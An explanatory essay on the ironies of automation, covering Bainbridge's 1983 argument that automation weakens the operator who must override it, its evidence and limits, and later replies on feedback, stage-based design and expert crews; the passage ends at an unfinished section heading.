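# The ironies of automation and whether operators can still override

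## What a person needs in order to override an automatic system

Automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder for the person who still has to do it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called such effects the ironies of automation in a 1983 paper, where she argued that automation weakens the operator it depends on. The subject belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It developed around power stations, chemical plants and cockpits, and now also covers machine-learning systems that read scans or recommend treatments. The operator is the person who remains responsible for a process, vehicle or decision that a machine partly handles. To override is to reject or replace what the machine does or recommends, correctly and in time.

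*Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, an article for control engineers, describes a chemical reactor with an alarm that sounds at 180 °C. An operator must then close a valve by hand within two minutes to prevent a runaway, a reaction that heats itself faster than the plant can cool it. We can extend this example with an automatic controller that has held the temperature steady for seven months. Tonight the controller's sensor has drifted and reads 15 degrees low, so the controller keeps feeding a reactor that is already too hot. The alarm uses a separate sensor. Near the end of a quiet night shift, the operator hears an alarm that contradicts the normal temperature on the screen.

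### The steps of an override

To override the controller, the operator must notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide not to follow the controller, know what to do instead, and do it before the two minutes run out. She also needs the authority and working controls to do it.

Even an attentive operator depends on equipment to notice a problem. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* describes how a tank's level sensor failed at the Buncefield oil depot in England, so the high-level alarm never reached the operator. A separate safety switch also failed, so it neither raised an alarm nor shut off the incoming fuel. The tank overflowed, causing £1 billion in losses. Even a working alarm may not help much if it usually sounds for no reason. According to an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), a false-alarm rate of 25% is enough for operators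 to stop relying on an alarm system. That figure is best read as a rule of thumb, but the reasoning behind it is sound. Every response takes time away from other work, so it is rational to ignore a bad alarm system, and neither training nor discipline will change that.

The hard part of the reactor case is working out what is wrong. Either the alarm is false, and closing the valve wastes a batch, or the controller's sensor is wrong. The operator can check the alarm against other readings, such as the pressure or the cooling water temperature. But people tend to explain away cues that conflict with their current picture of the plant, and after seven months of correct readings, the alarm is the obvious cue to dismiss. The AIChE article draws on a small study of 11 vessel overflows, which found that operators can fail at detection, diagnosis or response. According to the article, most failures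 occur in detection and diagnosis, and it is much less common for an operator to know what to do and then turn the wrong valve.

An operator who has diagnosed the problem correctly must still decide whether to act. Closing the valve stops production, and if she is wrong, everyone will know who did it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say that a person needs willingness to intervene, as well as skill and authority. They also point out that productivity targets can reward people for accepting a machine's output quickly.

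The operator then needs something to replace the controller. For the reactor, this is one valve. It can be far more, as when a pilot switches off an autopilot and has to fly the aircraft.

She has two minutes for all of this. If she spends 90 seconds checking the alarm against other readings, she has 30 left to reach the valve. In the article this example comes from, the operator counts as a protection only if testing and training show that operators can consistently act within the time available.

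A person also needs controls that work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to give a person influence. Its examples include a stop button that malfunctions and a workplace that disregards the person's actions by default.

A failure at any step defeats the whole override, so the chances multiply:

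P(override) = P(notice) × P(diagnose, having noticed) × … × P(able to act, having done the rest)

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six steps succeeds 95% of the time once the steps before it have succeeded. The override then succeeds with probability 0.95⁶, or about 0.74, so an operator who is good at every step still fails in about one emergency in four. Real chains can be longer. Logerot's *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?* adds that the instrument must be working and that nobody can have disabled or suppressed the alarm. Sometimes two operators must both respond correctly.

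Sterz and colleagues draw four conditions from the philosophy of moral responsibility. The person needs causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to reduce the risk. Most of these conditions correspond to the six steps, but a list of steps can miss self-control. They imagine somebody overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person cannot keep their mind from wandering. That overseer may have all the controls and permissions needed to intervene and still provide no protection.

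### Controlling, supervising and deciding with advice

An operator who controls by hand moves a valve, watches the temperature respond and moves the valve again. She has no automatic system to override, and she gets practice by doing the job. An operator who supervises leaves that work to an automatic system and takes back control when it goes wrong, which is called a takeover. A doctor who works with an adviser, a machine-learning system that recommends or flags, still decides and acts herself but can see the system's answer.

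Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish supervision from advice by what happens if the person does nothing. Under supervision, the process continues unless the person redirects it, while under advice it cannot proceed without the person. One machine can involve both. In their example of an automated car, a lane change waits for the driver's confirmation, while a change of route goes ahead unless the driver objects. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct it in the moment, so the driver provides no real-time protection for that function.

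A supervisor who fails has usually done nothing as the seconds pass and the machine continues, while a doctor fails by signing a wrong decision. Gaube and colleagues draw a similar line between handover, in which a person takes over once the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, and error detection, in which a person spots a bad output and decides whether to override it. They also set a more demanding standard, that person and machine together do better than either alone. To meet it, the person must also leave correct outputs in place.

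Baum and Laux argue that someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judging any of them, does not oversee the process, even though it cannot proceed without them. A harder problem, they argue, is that a check is useful only if the checker's judgement is at least partly independent of the machine, and long use may erode that independence. In their thought experiment, an intensive-care clinician has worked with an early-warning system for so long that she has come to assess danger in patients by the patterns its predictive models use. She can still override the system, but it has partly shaped the judgement she would use to do so.

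### The four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different extent. In each row of the table, the machine takes on one more stage of treating a hospital patient with diabetes who needs insulin.

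| Stage | What the machine adds | What the nurse still does |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes | Judges the trend, chooses a dose, gives it |
| Analysing it | Software predicts where glucose is heading | Chooses a dose, gives it |
| Selecting an action | Software recommends a dose | Accepts or changes the dose, gives it |
| Carrying it out | A pump delivers the dose | Watches, and intervenes if the dose is wrong |

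The degree of automation is how much of this noticing, interpreting, deciding and acting the machine does. A machine that only analyses or recommends is an adviser. Once it also carries out the action, the nurse becomes a supervisor.

The same fault has different effects at different degrees of automation. Suppose the patient rolls onto the sensor and the pressure makes it read too low. If the machine only measures, the nurse sees an odd number beside a patient who looks well, and can check it with a drop of blood. If the machine does everything, the pump may have cut the insulin before anybody has looked at the reading. Parasuraman and colleagues argued more generally that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. A nurse supervising the fully automatic system has a different job from one whose machine only measures, and watching a pump gives her no practice in choosing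 doses.

### Why designers name a person as the barrier

In safety engineering, a barrier is anything that stops a threat from becoming an accident. *Representing Human Factors in Bow Ties as per the new CCPS/EI Book* (Manton, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes active barriers, which must detect a threat, decide what to do and act, from passive barriers, such as the wall around a fuel tank, and continuous ones, such as ventilation. The reactor alarm and its operator together form an active barrier. According to *The CIEHF White Paper on Human Factors in Barrier Management* (McLeod and Randle, 2017), a barrier must be able to stop the accident on its own in the conditions likely at the time. Its parts must be specific to the threat and independent of other protections against it, and somebody must be able to audit it. Training and a good safety culture support barriers but don't qualify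 as barriers themselves.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts how the practice grew out of the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. A protective measure's safety credit is the reduction in risk that a safety case attributes to it.

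People are among the barriers largely because engineers cannot fully verify the machine. To do so, they would have to show that it behaves correctly in every situation that can arise. They can come close for a simple relay that shuts a valve at a set temperature, but nobody can even list the situations for a system that learned from examples to find bleeding on head scans. Designers assign the remaining risk to a person, hoping the person will cope with cases nobody foresaw.

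The EU's AI Act contains the same reasoning. Its rule on human oversight, the European Commission's *Article 14*, focuses particularly on risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Providers must enable the people in charge to monitor the system, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system in a safe state. This covers much of the six steps, but the article doesn't explicitly address how much time the person will have. Process Improvement Institute (2026), a consultancy, makes a more practical argument about process plants, that a person can recognise a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown.

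These are decent reasons for wanting a person there, but they are not evidence that the person will succeed, and industry often neglects that question. *Human Factors in Barrier Thinking* (2015) describes human performance as the most widely relied on barrier in industries with the potential for major accidents. Yet McLeod and Randle observe that equipment serving as a barrier typically comes with a performance specification, while barrier diagrams that rely on people rarely, if ever, specify how well those people must perform. They also observe that organisations often have unrealistic expectations of what people will manage in the circumstances. Bunn (2025), of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, reports that performance standards for safety-critical tasks are still a relative weakness in what the regulator sees.

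### What can weaken while the machine works well

Situation awareness means knowing the current state of a process, what it means and what will happen next. The reactor operator has situation awareness if she knows that the true temperature is 180 °C, that the controller is therefore working from a bad reading, and that a runaway is two minutes away. An operator who no longer takes part in control is out of the loop, and is therefore slower to notice and handle a failure.

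Complacency is checking a machine less often than its chance of failure warrants, usually after long reliable service. If a sensor fails once in ten years and a failure does little harm, an operator who seldom looks at it may be checking it often enough.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to miss what it failed to flag, despite other available evidence. For example, a radiologist may overlook a visible bleed because the software marked nothing. Sterz and colleagues quote an older description of the machine's output as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The AI Act names the bias and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. This is a modest requirement, since people who know about the bias can still have it.

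Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work. It can happen to the reactor operator if she ran the plant by hand for ten years before the controller arrived. A trainee who joined afterwards may never acquire the skill, and this is called never-skilling. Detecting either one requires measuring unaided performance, which is how well a person does the task with the machine switched off, because good results with the machine running don't show whether the person has the skill.

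Seven months of steady temperature are good evidence that the controller works. But during that time the operator has not had to close a valve or trace a fault, and she has been right to believe the screen every time. To override the controller successfully in those two minutes, she needs skill, an understanding of what the plant is doing and some readiness to doubt the controller. The controller's good performance may remove these conditions.

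## Bainbridge's argument that automation weakens the operator it depends on

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and investigators found that operator mistakes had contributed. Strauch (2017), a former accident investigator, writes in a tribute to Bainbridge, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, that managers, designers and regulators responded by calling for operators to be taken out of such systems. But automation had so far mostly changed the operator's job. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes how automation had created more and more jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do over the previous 15 years.

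Wiener and Curry (1980) raised the same worry about aviation in *Flight-Deck Automation*, where they questioned the assumption that automation can eliminate human error. One of their examples is a twin-engined airliner that took off from Los Angeles in 1979. It carried a device that detects a loss of engine power and feathers the propeller, turning the blades edge-on to the air to reduce drag. The device was meant to stop pilots from shutting down the wrong engine in a hurry. A broken hydraulic hose triggered it on the right engine, which was healthy. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was also healthy, and the aircraft ditched in the Pacific, with loss of life.

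Wiener and Curry listed accidents, open questions and guidelines for cockpits. In the five-page *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) turned similar concerns into a general argument, drawn mainly from process plants. By November 2016, 1,800 scholarly works had cited Bainbridge's paper, compared with 564 for Wiener and Curry's. Strauch suggests that its generality, timing and brevity all helped.

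Strauch also traces the paper's ideas to Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied how operators make errors. Bainbridge has rejected this. She trained in a research group at Oxford in the early 1960s, before Rasmussen published on operators, and she thought his models left out how a person builds up an overview of a changing situation. She thinks this overview is one of the things an operator loses under automation.

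### The six premises

Bainbridge defines an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. Here the unexpected result is that a more advanced control system may depend more on its operator. Her argument has six premises, though she did not number them:

1. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator.
2. Manual skill fades when people do not use it.
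3. People gain knowledge of a process, and keep it ready to recall, only by using it.
4. Knowledge of what the process is doing at the moment takes time to build up.
5. Nobody can watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour.
6. Operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong.

She concludes that automating a process gives the operator a task that is possible only for someone who is already controlling it.

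The premise about designers is close to true by definition, since a task that nobody can automate either stays with a person or goes undone. Bainbridge adds the factual claim that the remaining tasks can be an arbitrary collection that designers have given little thought to supporting, but she has no survey of control rooms to back this up. The premise about takeovers is also mostly conceptual. If operators step in only when the automatic system cannot cope, they do so under difficult conditions, except during false alarms and planned handovers. She infers that they then need more skill than average and a lighter workload than average.

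So far the argument covers only what an emergency demands. The conclusion that the operator will fail to meet those demands also depends on the other four premises, which are claims about human beings and could turn out to be false or exaggerated.

On manual skill, Bainbridge cites studies of operators making a step change, which moves a process from one steady level to another, such as a reactor from 150 °C to 160 °C. Experienced operators used the fewest possible actions and brought the output quickly and smoothly to the new level, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the target. The experts had learned both timing and gain, which is how far the process moves for a given turn of the valve. She thinks these refinements are especially likely to fade.

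To see why gain matters, suppose the reactor is 10 degrees too cold and the operator lets each correction take full effect before making the next. If every correction is 1.5 times the right size, the temperature overshoots by 5 degrees, then undershoots by 2.5, and settles. At 2.2 times the right size, it overshoots by 12 degrees, then undershoots by 14.4, and the swings keep growing. Each correction multiplies the error by (1 − k), where k is the correction divided by the right size, so the swings grow whenever k is above 2.

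An operator who starts such an oscillation also has trouble telling whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from her own adjustments to the valve. The extra corrections add to her workload during an emergency.

The studies compared experts with beginners, however, and Bainbridge cites nothing for the further claim that an expert who spends years monitoring becomes something like a beginner again. Wiener and Curry had reports from trainers that pilots who used automatic equipment extensively had perceptibly lost skill, such as copilots who moved from highly automated wide-body jets to become captains on simpler aircraft. One training manager wrote that good copilots became inactive or complacent after as little as eight or nine months on the automated aircraft, and that he had doubled part of their training time. But Wiener and Curry knew of no accident in which investigators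 had named lost flying skill as a contributing factor. They listed the rate of loss, and whether practice could prevent it, as open questions. Bainbridge's claim was plausible in 1983, but the evidence for it was largely instructors' impressions.

Operators who face an unfamiliar fault must also invent a response, which requires knowing how the process behaves. Bainbridge argues that people retrieve knowledge more efficiently the more often they use it, and she asks readers to think of a school subject they passed an exam in and have ignored since. She also says that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback, which is too strong if taken literally, because people learn something from manuals and lectures. The argument requires only her more cautious claim that classroom theory without practical exercises probably leaves people understanding and remembering little.

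The premise about the present state of the plant comes from a habit of manual operators. According to Bainbridge, they might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. They used that time to go beyond the readings and work out predictions and decisions, for instance that one vessel was warming slowly and would need more cooling before the next delivery. An operator who must suddenly take over an automated plant, such as the reactor operator in the earlier example, who has two minutes, has had no such preparation and must act on minimal information until there is time to check and think.

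This would handicap even an operator with perfect manual skill, though it is harder to tell how badly. Operators' habit of arriving early shows that they found the time useful, but not how much worse they would have done without it.

Bainbridge draws on vigilance experiments to conclude that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare signals for more than about half an hour. Monitoring therefore requires an automatic alarm, but then somebody must notice when the alarm stops working. A traditional solution is to make operators log readings, but she points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Calling a supervisor doesn't help much either, because the supervisor has had no more practice than the operator.

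Wiener and Curry were more careful with the vigilance research. In most of those studies, people had to detect something simple, such as a light. A pilot who monitors fuel has to combine speed, distance, rate of consumption and the amount left in the tank. Wiener and Curry wanted researchers to study vigilance again in tasks like that.

The four losses affect different steps of an override. Poor vigilance makes it harder to notice a problem, missing knowledge makes it harder to diagnose one, and a loss of manual skill matters once the operator starts turning valves. A remedy for one loss may not help with the others. For example, a week on a simulator can restore manual skill, but the operator would still need to know what the plant has been doing during the current shift.

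### The first generation of supervisors

Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated systems of her day were "riding on" the skills of the former manual operators who monitored them. Later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

Suppose a plant installs automatic control in 1980 and keeps its operators, who have run the process by hand for 15 years. Their skills may fade, but they can still draw on that experience when the controller fails. The plant does well, and its managers conclude that supervision works. By 2005 these operators have retired. The equipment, alarms and procedures may be the same, but the people now on shift have never run the process by hand. This is never-skilling, and refresher training cannot fix it because these operators never learned the skills in the first place.

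If this argument is right, an automated plant's good record in its first decade is weak evidence about its third. Anyone who believes the argument can also explain away a good record by saying that the losses have yet to arrive. That explanation is no longer valid once nearly everyone in the control room has trained under automation. If those operators still handle its failures well without special practice, the concern was mistaken.

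Automation could also help people acquire a skill. Wiener and Curry noted that, according to research on training, beginners may learn a complex task effectively if they practise one part while a machine handles the rest. But they asked whether having to learn the automatic equipment as well would cancel the benefit.

### Checking a machine that decides better

The argument so far depends on how much skill, knowledge and attention operators lose. Bainbridge's strongest point would apply even to an operator who had lost none of them.

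A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. Such a controller might adjust 40 valves every second based on 200 readings. If designers can fully specify how to make these decisions, a computer will make them faster than a person, take more factors into account and apply the criteria more accurately. The operator can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, because she would have to repeat its calculations as fast as it does them.

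The operator can still judge whether the computer's decisions look acceptable, but this also takes knowledge. In some processes the temperature has to follow a set path over several hours, so a reading that is right at two in the morning may be wrong at three, and the operator needs special training or a special display to know that. Bainbridge then raises a deeper difficulty, which arises when the company uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough for these decisions. If the operator disagrees with the computer, the computer may be wrong, or the operator may be showing the poor judgement that led the company to buy it, and Bainbridge calls the monitor's task impossible.

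People can often recognise a bad result without being able to produce a good one. An operator who could never calculate 40 valve settings can still see that a tank is overflowing, or use a second thermometer to discover that the controller's reading is wrong. Checking is hardest when the operator has no independent evidence, or when the result becomes visible only after it is too late to change anything.

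The irony also depends on why the company bought the machine. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) restate it in terms of a system that does the job more reliably *or more cheaply* than the operator. If the machine is only cheaper, the operator's judgement may be as good as the machine's, and asking her to check it is not ironic.

Bainbridge concludes that if operators must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to work at a pace they can follow, using methods and criteria they understand, even when this is technically less efficient. Otherwise an operator who doubts the computer's answer cannot trace the steps to see how far she agrees.

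### Following a computer's advice

In the last part of the paper, Bainbridge discusses computers that leave the decision to a person. She dismisses one arrangement, in which the computer issues instructions and the operator only carries them out, because the computer might as well directly operate a device more reliable than the operator.

Advice leaves the operator more to do. It can concern a problem's underlying cause, the relative importance of several problems, the actions available or how to carry them out. Bainbridge nonetheless expects operators who follow advice to react more slowly, and with less integrated actions, than those who generate the whole sequence themselves. She also expects them to get no practice in being "intelligent" (her quotation marks).

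Suppose a plant computer reports that a pump has failed and recommends opening a bypass valve. The operator agrees and opens it, which gives her practice in using the valve but not in working out from odd readings that a pump has failed. After 50 such events, she may not have diagnosed any of them herself, and she will need that skill if the computer misdiagnoses the next one.

Computer advice can also add to the operator's work. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well.

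Bainbridge extends the concern to displays. Memory research suggested that people remember information better the more they think about its meaning. Operators might therefore learn very little about the plant from a display so clear that they can take it in without thinking. She calls this speculation, and she cites no experiment for her claim about practice either. Both predictions are definite enough to test, for example by having some people work with advice and others without it, then comparing their unaided performance.

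### Her remedies and their limits

Bainbridge did not propose a return to manual control. Much of the paper consists of remedies, most of which come with a problem attached.

Bainbridge recommends alarms where people must notice an unlikely event quickly, and if necessary alarms on the alarms. But too many flashing red lights confuse operators. Wiener and Curry counted 188 warnings and caution alerts on the Boeing 707 and 455 on the 747. A display can also show the target value beside the actual one, but operators will not watch it if the controller hardly ever fails. A computer that can generate the target value could also compare the two itself.

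Automatic shutdown removes the need for a takeover, and it is Bainbridge's first choice where stopping is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight cannot stop. For processes like this, the answer depends on how fast things go wrong:

- If the process can safely wait for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand.
- If there is less time, operators may be able to "buy time" with responses they have drilled thoroughly. This takes frequent practice on a realistic simulator, and enough understanding of possible failures to be sure that the drills cover every category.
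- If a failure develops within seconds, as it can in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, only a reliable automatic response will do. Where engineers cannot provide one and the costs of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the process.

Bainbridge suggested that operators could preserve their manual skill by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift. She foresaw that some readers would find this laughable, and told them to provide simulators instead. She also knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, because otherwise the operators switched it to manual. Wiener and Curry noticed that many pilots regularly turned off the autopilot to keep up their flying skills. However, Strauch reports that the airline whose Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco in 2013 had discouraged its pilots from doing this.

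According to Bainbridge, a very primitive simulator can convey the basic behaviour of a process, and still pictures of a control panel are enough for learning to recognise some faults. Operators need a realistic simulator to learn fast, accurate reactions, and one that shows changes over time to learn to recognise faults from those changes. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommends teaching general strategies and giving trainees practice with rare events that the trainer knows about and they don't. Written procedures can't cover every possibility either, and she finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

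Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, even though they seem to need it least. Operators in a plant with frequent alarms get plenty of experience as part of their normal work. In a plant that almost never needs them to step in, the employer has to pay for all of that experience separately.

Bainbridge's last remedy is to build machines that fail obviously. But a controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose deposits gradually block the cooling pipes of a reactor. The controller opens the coolant valve a little further each day, so the temperature on the screen stays normal. When the valve is fully open, the temperature begins to climb, and the operator learns of a problem that began weeks earlier. She recommends that the automatic system also watch for unusual control movements, such as the valve's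 steady opening, though this gives the operator one more automatic monitor to depend on.

Wiener and Curry describe the danger of unobtrusive failures in flight. The autopilot of a Boeing 707 disengaged over the Atlantic without the crew noticing, and the aircraft went into a steep spiral. It lost 30,000 of its 36,000 feet of altitude before the crew regained control. In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Airlines jet near Miami became absorbed in a faulty indicator light, did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged, and flew into the ground.

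### What Bainbridge did not claim

Bainbridge says that automation can expand the problems with the human operator, and that automating a process does not necessarily remove the difficulties. She never says that it makes systems less safe overall. Later accounts can make her argument sound stronger than it is. Hollnagel and Dekker attribute to her a definition of irony as a solution that makes something worse, but her own definition requires only a result opposite to the expected one.

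Bainbridge also reports evidence in favour of automation. Ephrath and Young, whom she cites, found that people controlled a single variable better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots planned more during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was on, possibly because it left them free to think.

Wiener and Curry went further than Bainbridge, questioning whether automation always makes the whole system safer and suspecting that cockpits might already have too much of it. Yet they strongly favoured the ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots who are flying too close to the ground. Crashes into terrain fell sharply after the US Congress required it in 1974, even though pilots complained about its false alarms.

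Accidents have generally become less frequent since then. According to Strauch, two or three major air transport accidents a year were not unusual in the United States in 1983. When he wrote his tribute, the latest fatal accident there involving a commercial jet was in 2013. He credits better equipment, procedures, oversight and training, among other things, but still finds Bainbridge's ironies in the accidents that happened. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) likewise concluded in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

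Automation can make operators worse at handling dangerous upsets and still reduce accidents. Suppose a manually controlled plant has 100 dangerous upsets a year and its operators mishandle 1% of them, causing one accident a year. Automation reduces the upsets to two a year, but the operators, now out of practice, mishandle 10% of them. The plant then averages one accident every five years, an 80% reduction.

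It is dangerous to plan an automated plant as if its operators were still as skilled as they were before automation. An engineer who assumes that they still mishandle only 1% of upsets will expect one accident in 50 years, but the plant will have ten in that time.

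## Three replies to the argument

Researchers have answered Bainbridge's argument in three ways. Some blame the machine's design and think a better one would keep the operator able to step in. Others doubt that evidence from simple laboratory tasks applies to trained crews in complex plants. The most radical answer is to stop relying on the operator and build machines that fail safely by themselves.

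### Better feedback

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) accepted the difficulties that Bainbridge and others had described, but he blamed them on a lack of feedback. One of his cases is a China Airlines 747 whose outer right engine slowly lost power over the Pacific in 1985. The aircraft should have swung to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. By then the crew had too little time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

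Norman asks readers to compare a captain who hands control to the autopilot with one who hands it to the first officer. Neither captain is flying the aircraft. But a first officer who had to keep correcting for a weak engine would probably have mentioned it, and the captain would have started looking for the cause much earlier. The autopilot made the same corrections without reporting them. Norman concludes that handing over control does not by itself leave a captain ignorant of what is happening.

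He supports this with a pilot's report of a fuel leak. The second officer noticed that the level was falling in a tank that was not supposed to be feeding the engines. He didn't know why, but he mentioned it to the captain, who sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window. Meanwhile the captain saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. The autopilot had been holding the aircraft level against an imbalance that reached about 2,000 pounds.

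People can also lose track of what is happening when there is no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated, possibly by a fatal heart attack. The first officer told him that they were too low and got no reply, but this captain, who was also president of the airline and had just hired him, hardly ever replied. In a simulator study at United Airlines, captains pretended to become incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

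The Cape Cod case also shows a limit of Norman's remedy. The first officer could see that the aircraft was descending too steeply and too fast, and the United study found that first officers were reluctant to take control. Better feedback helps a person notice and diagnose a problem, but it helps less when that person is unwilling to intervene.

Norman thought that designers neglect feedback because the machine works without it. A programmer could easily make an autopilot report that it was correcting more than usual, but nobody knew how to provide such feedback for faults that designers had not foreseen. Adding alarms would not solve the problem, because each one sounds at a fixed threshold and together they overwhelm people. A machine that commented on everything would be like a back-seat driver. Norman argued that designers should make automation either more intelligent or less, because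 existing systems were powerful enough to take over the work but not to handle every abnormality or keep people informed.

This view is hard to falsify. In the fuel leak, the turned wheel already showed the problem. When Norman took part in an informal simulator re-enactment, the second officer missed the wheel even though he had read the accident report. Norman reasonably explains this by saying that the wheel was a poor cue. But if every missed signal is taken as proof that the feedback was inappropriate, no accident can refute him. To test the claim, designers have to commit to a display in advance and see whether operators can use it to detect faults.

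Bainbridge had also warned that automatic controllers hide faults by compensating for them, so she and Norman disagree mainly about how much of the problem better feedback would fix. In the reactor example, a display might have shown the feed rate creeping up for hours while the temperature on the screen stayed flat. The operator would then have known more about the plant when the alarm sounded. Norman adds that people need feedback to learn how a system responds, so a good display might also preserve some of the operator's knowledge, but it would not provide practice in controlling the reactor by hand.

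Feedback has since become part of official guidance. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, calls for automated systems to keep users informed of their operating mode, intent, function and output, and to alert them when the automation fails or degrades.

### Choosing what to automate

Designers can also decide which work to leave to the operator. Parasuraman and colleagues offered their four stages as an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. For the hospital patient with diabetes, software could predict glucose levels and leave the choice of dose to the nurse. She would have to keep track of the patient's condition to choose, and would get practice with each dose.

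This may leave patients worse off when the software is working properly, because it might have chosen better doses than the nurse. The designer has to weigh that loss against the harm a nurse could prevent when the software is wrong. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, presents this kind of trade-off as a model for design and defends the model against doubts about its usefulness.

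Mica Endsley, a researcher on situation awareness, describes an "automation conundrum" in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017): as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over. This is close to Bainbridge's view, but Endsley also argues, in *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, that careful design of the interface and of the form of automation can maintain awareness. Her slides list what people need to know about a machine they work with, including its goals, current status, ability to perform its tasks and next actions.

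In *The Human Side of Automation*, Norman (2014) suggests a different division of work for cars, in which the driver decides where to go, when to turn and how fast to travel, and the machine works out exactly how much to steer, brake and accelerate. He calls this collaboration and contrasts it with supervision, in which the driver has nothing to do until something goes wrong. He objects to official levels of automation because they start from whatever engineers can automate and leave the rest to people, which was also Bainbridge's complaint.

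The driver can be involved in other ways. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) present a debate over whether driver and machine should control the car together or trade control back and forth. A driver who chooses the speed and the turns will probably pay more attention than one who only watches. But he gets no practice in emergency braking or steering, so he may see the danger in time and still handle it badly.

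### Students and control-room crews

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning study how people work with automation in realistic simulators of complex plants. They doubt that researchers can predict how much a given degree of automation will help or harm a trained crew. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they criticize the claim that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the machine works and worsens it when the machine fails. This claim is known as the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

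Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defend this claim in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Some of them had supported it with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 included anyone other than students. One used military personnel on a task outside their expertise, another gave serving personnel a futuristic task that only partly matched what they knew, and the other two tested air traffic controllers and airline pilots. The meta-analysis may therefore show how students perform after a few hours of training but reveal little about a licensed crew running a nuclear plant.

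Jamieson and Skraaning argue that researchers cannot simply allow for the difference, for example by assuming that the effect is half as large in experts. They agree with Charles Perrow, who wrote about accidents in complex technology, that simple and complex systems differ in kind. They consider the behaviour of a complex system essentially unpredictable because it emerges from interactions among the system's parts. If they are right, no correction factor can turn a result about a student's task into a prediction about a power station. They would rather build prototypes, test them in realistic settings and derive design principles from the results.

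They also doubt that "more automation" means much in a real cockpit. They quote a 2013 report for the US aviation regulator, which describes several airlines that gave pilots a ranking of automation levels. The airlines later abandoned it because pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions independently and in different combinations. A pilot who uses only the autopilot and one who uses only the automatic throttle don't fit on a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. The lack of a reply is weak evidence, but the airlines had tried the idea in practice.

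Collecting more data might not help either. A prediction for a new control room would require measurements of human performance in similar conditions, and one of the critics Jamieson and Skraaning cite wrote in 1985 that such data would probably never exist. Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that the underlying concepts are faulty, since 65 years of work on them has produced only unreliable predictions. They welcome models that include teamwork and trust but warn against relying on any one of these alone.

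This criticism weakens the case for choosing a degree of automation more than it weakens Bainbridge's argument. A designer who leaves the choice of dose to the nurse has to predict that this will help her notice and correct an error. Bainbridge made no such predictions about levels of automation, and much of her argument concerns people who run industrial plants. Her claims about vigilance are more vulnerable, because there she did generalise from laboratory experiments.

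Unpredictability is also a poor reason for confidence in the crew. Laboratory results that can't show trained operators will fail can't show they will cope either, and a result from one nuclear simulator may not apply to an oil refinery. The sceptics' case is stronger if trained crews do well in realistic tests. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports such a test, with expert operators in a full simulator. Wickens and colleagues concede that the earlier research included too few real operators, but reply that in this test the plant's equipment failed while the system assisting the operators kept working. They regard the question as open.

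### Removing the person as the fallback

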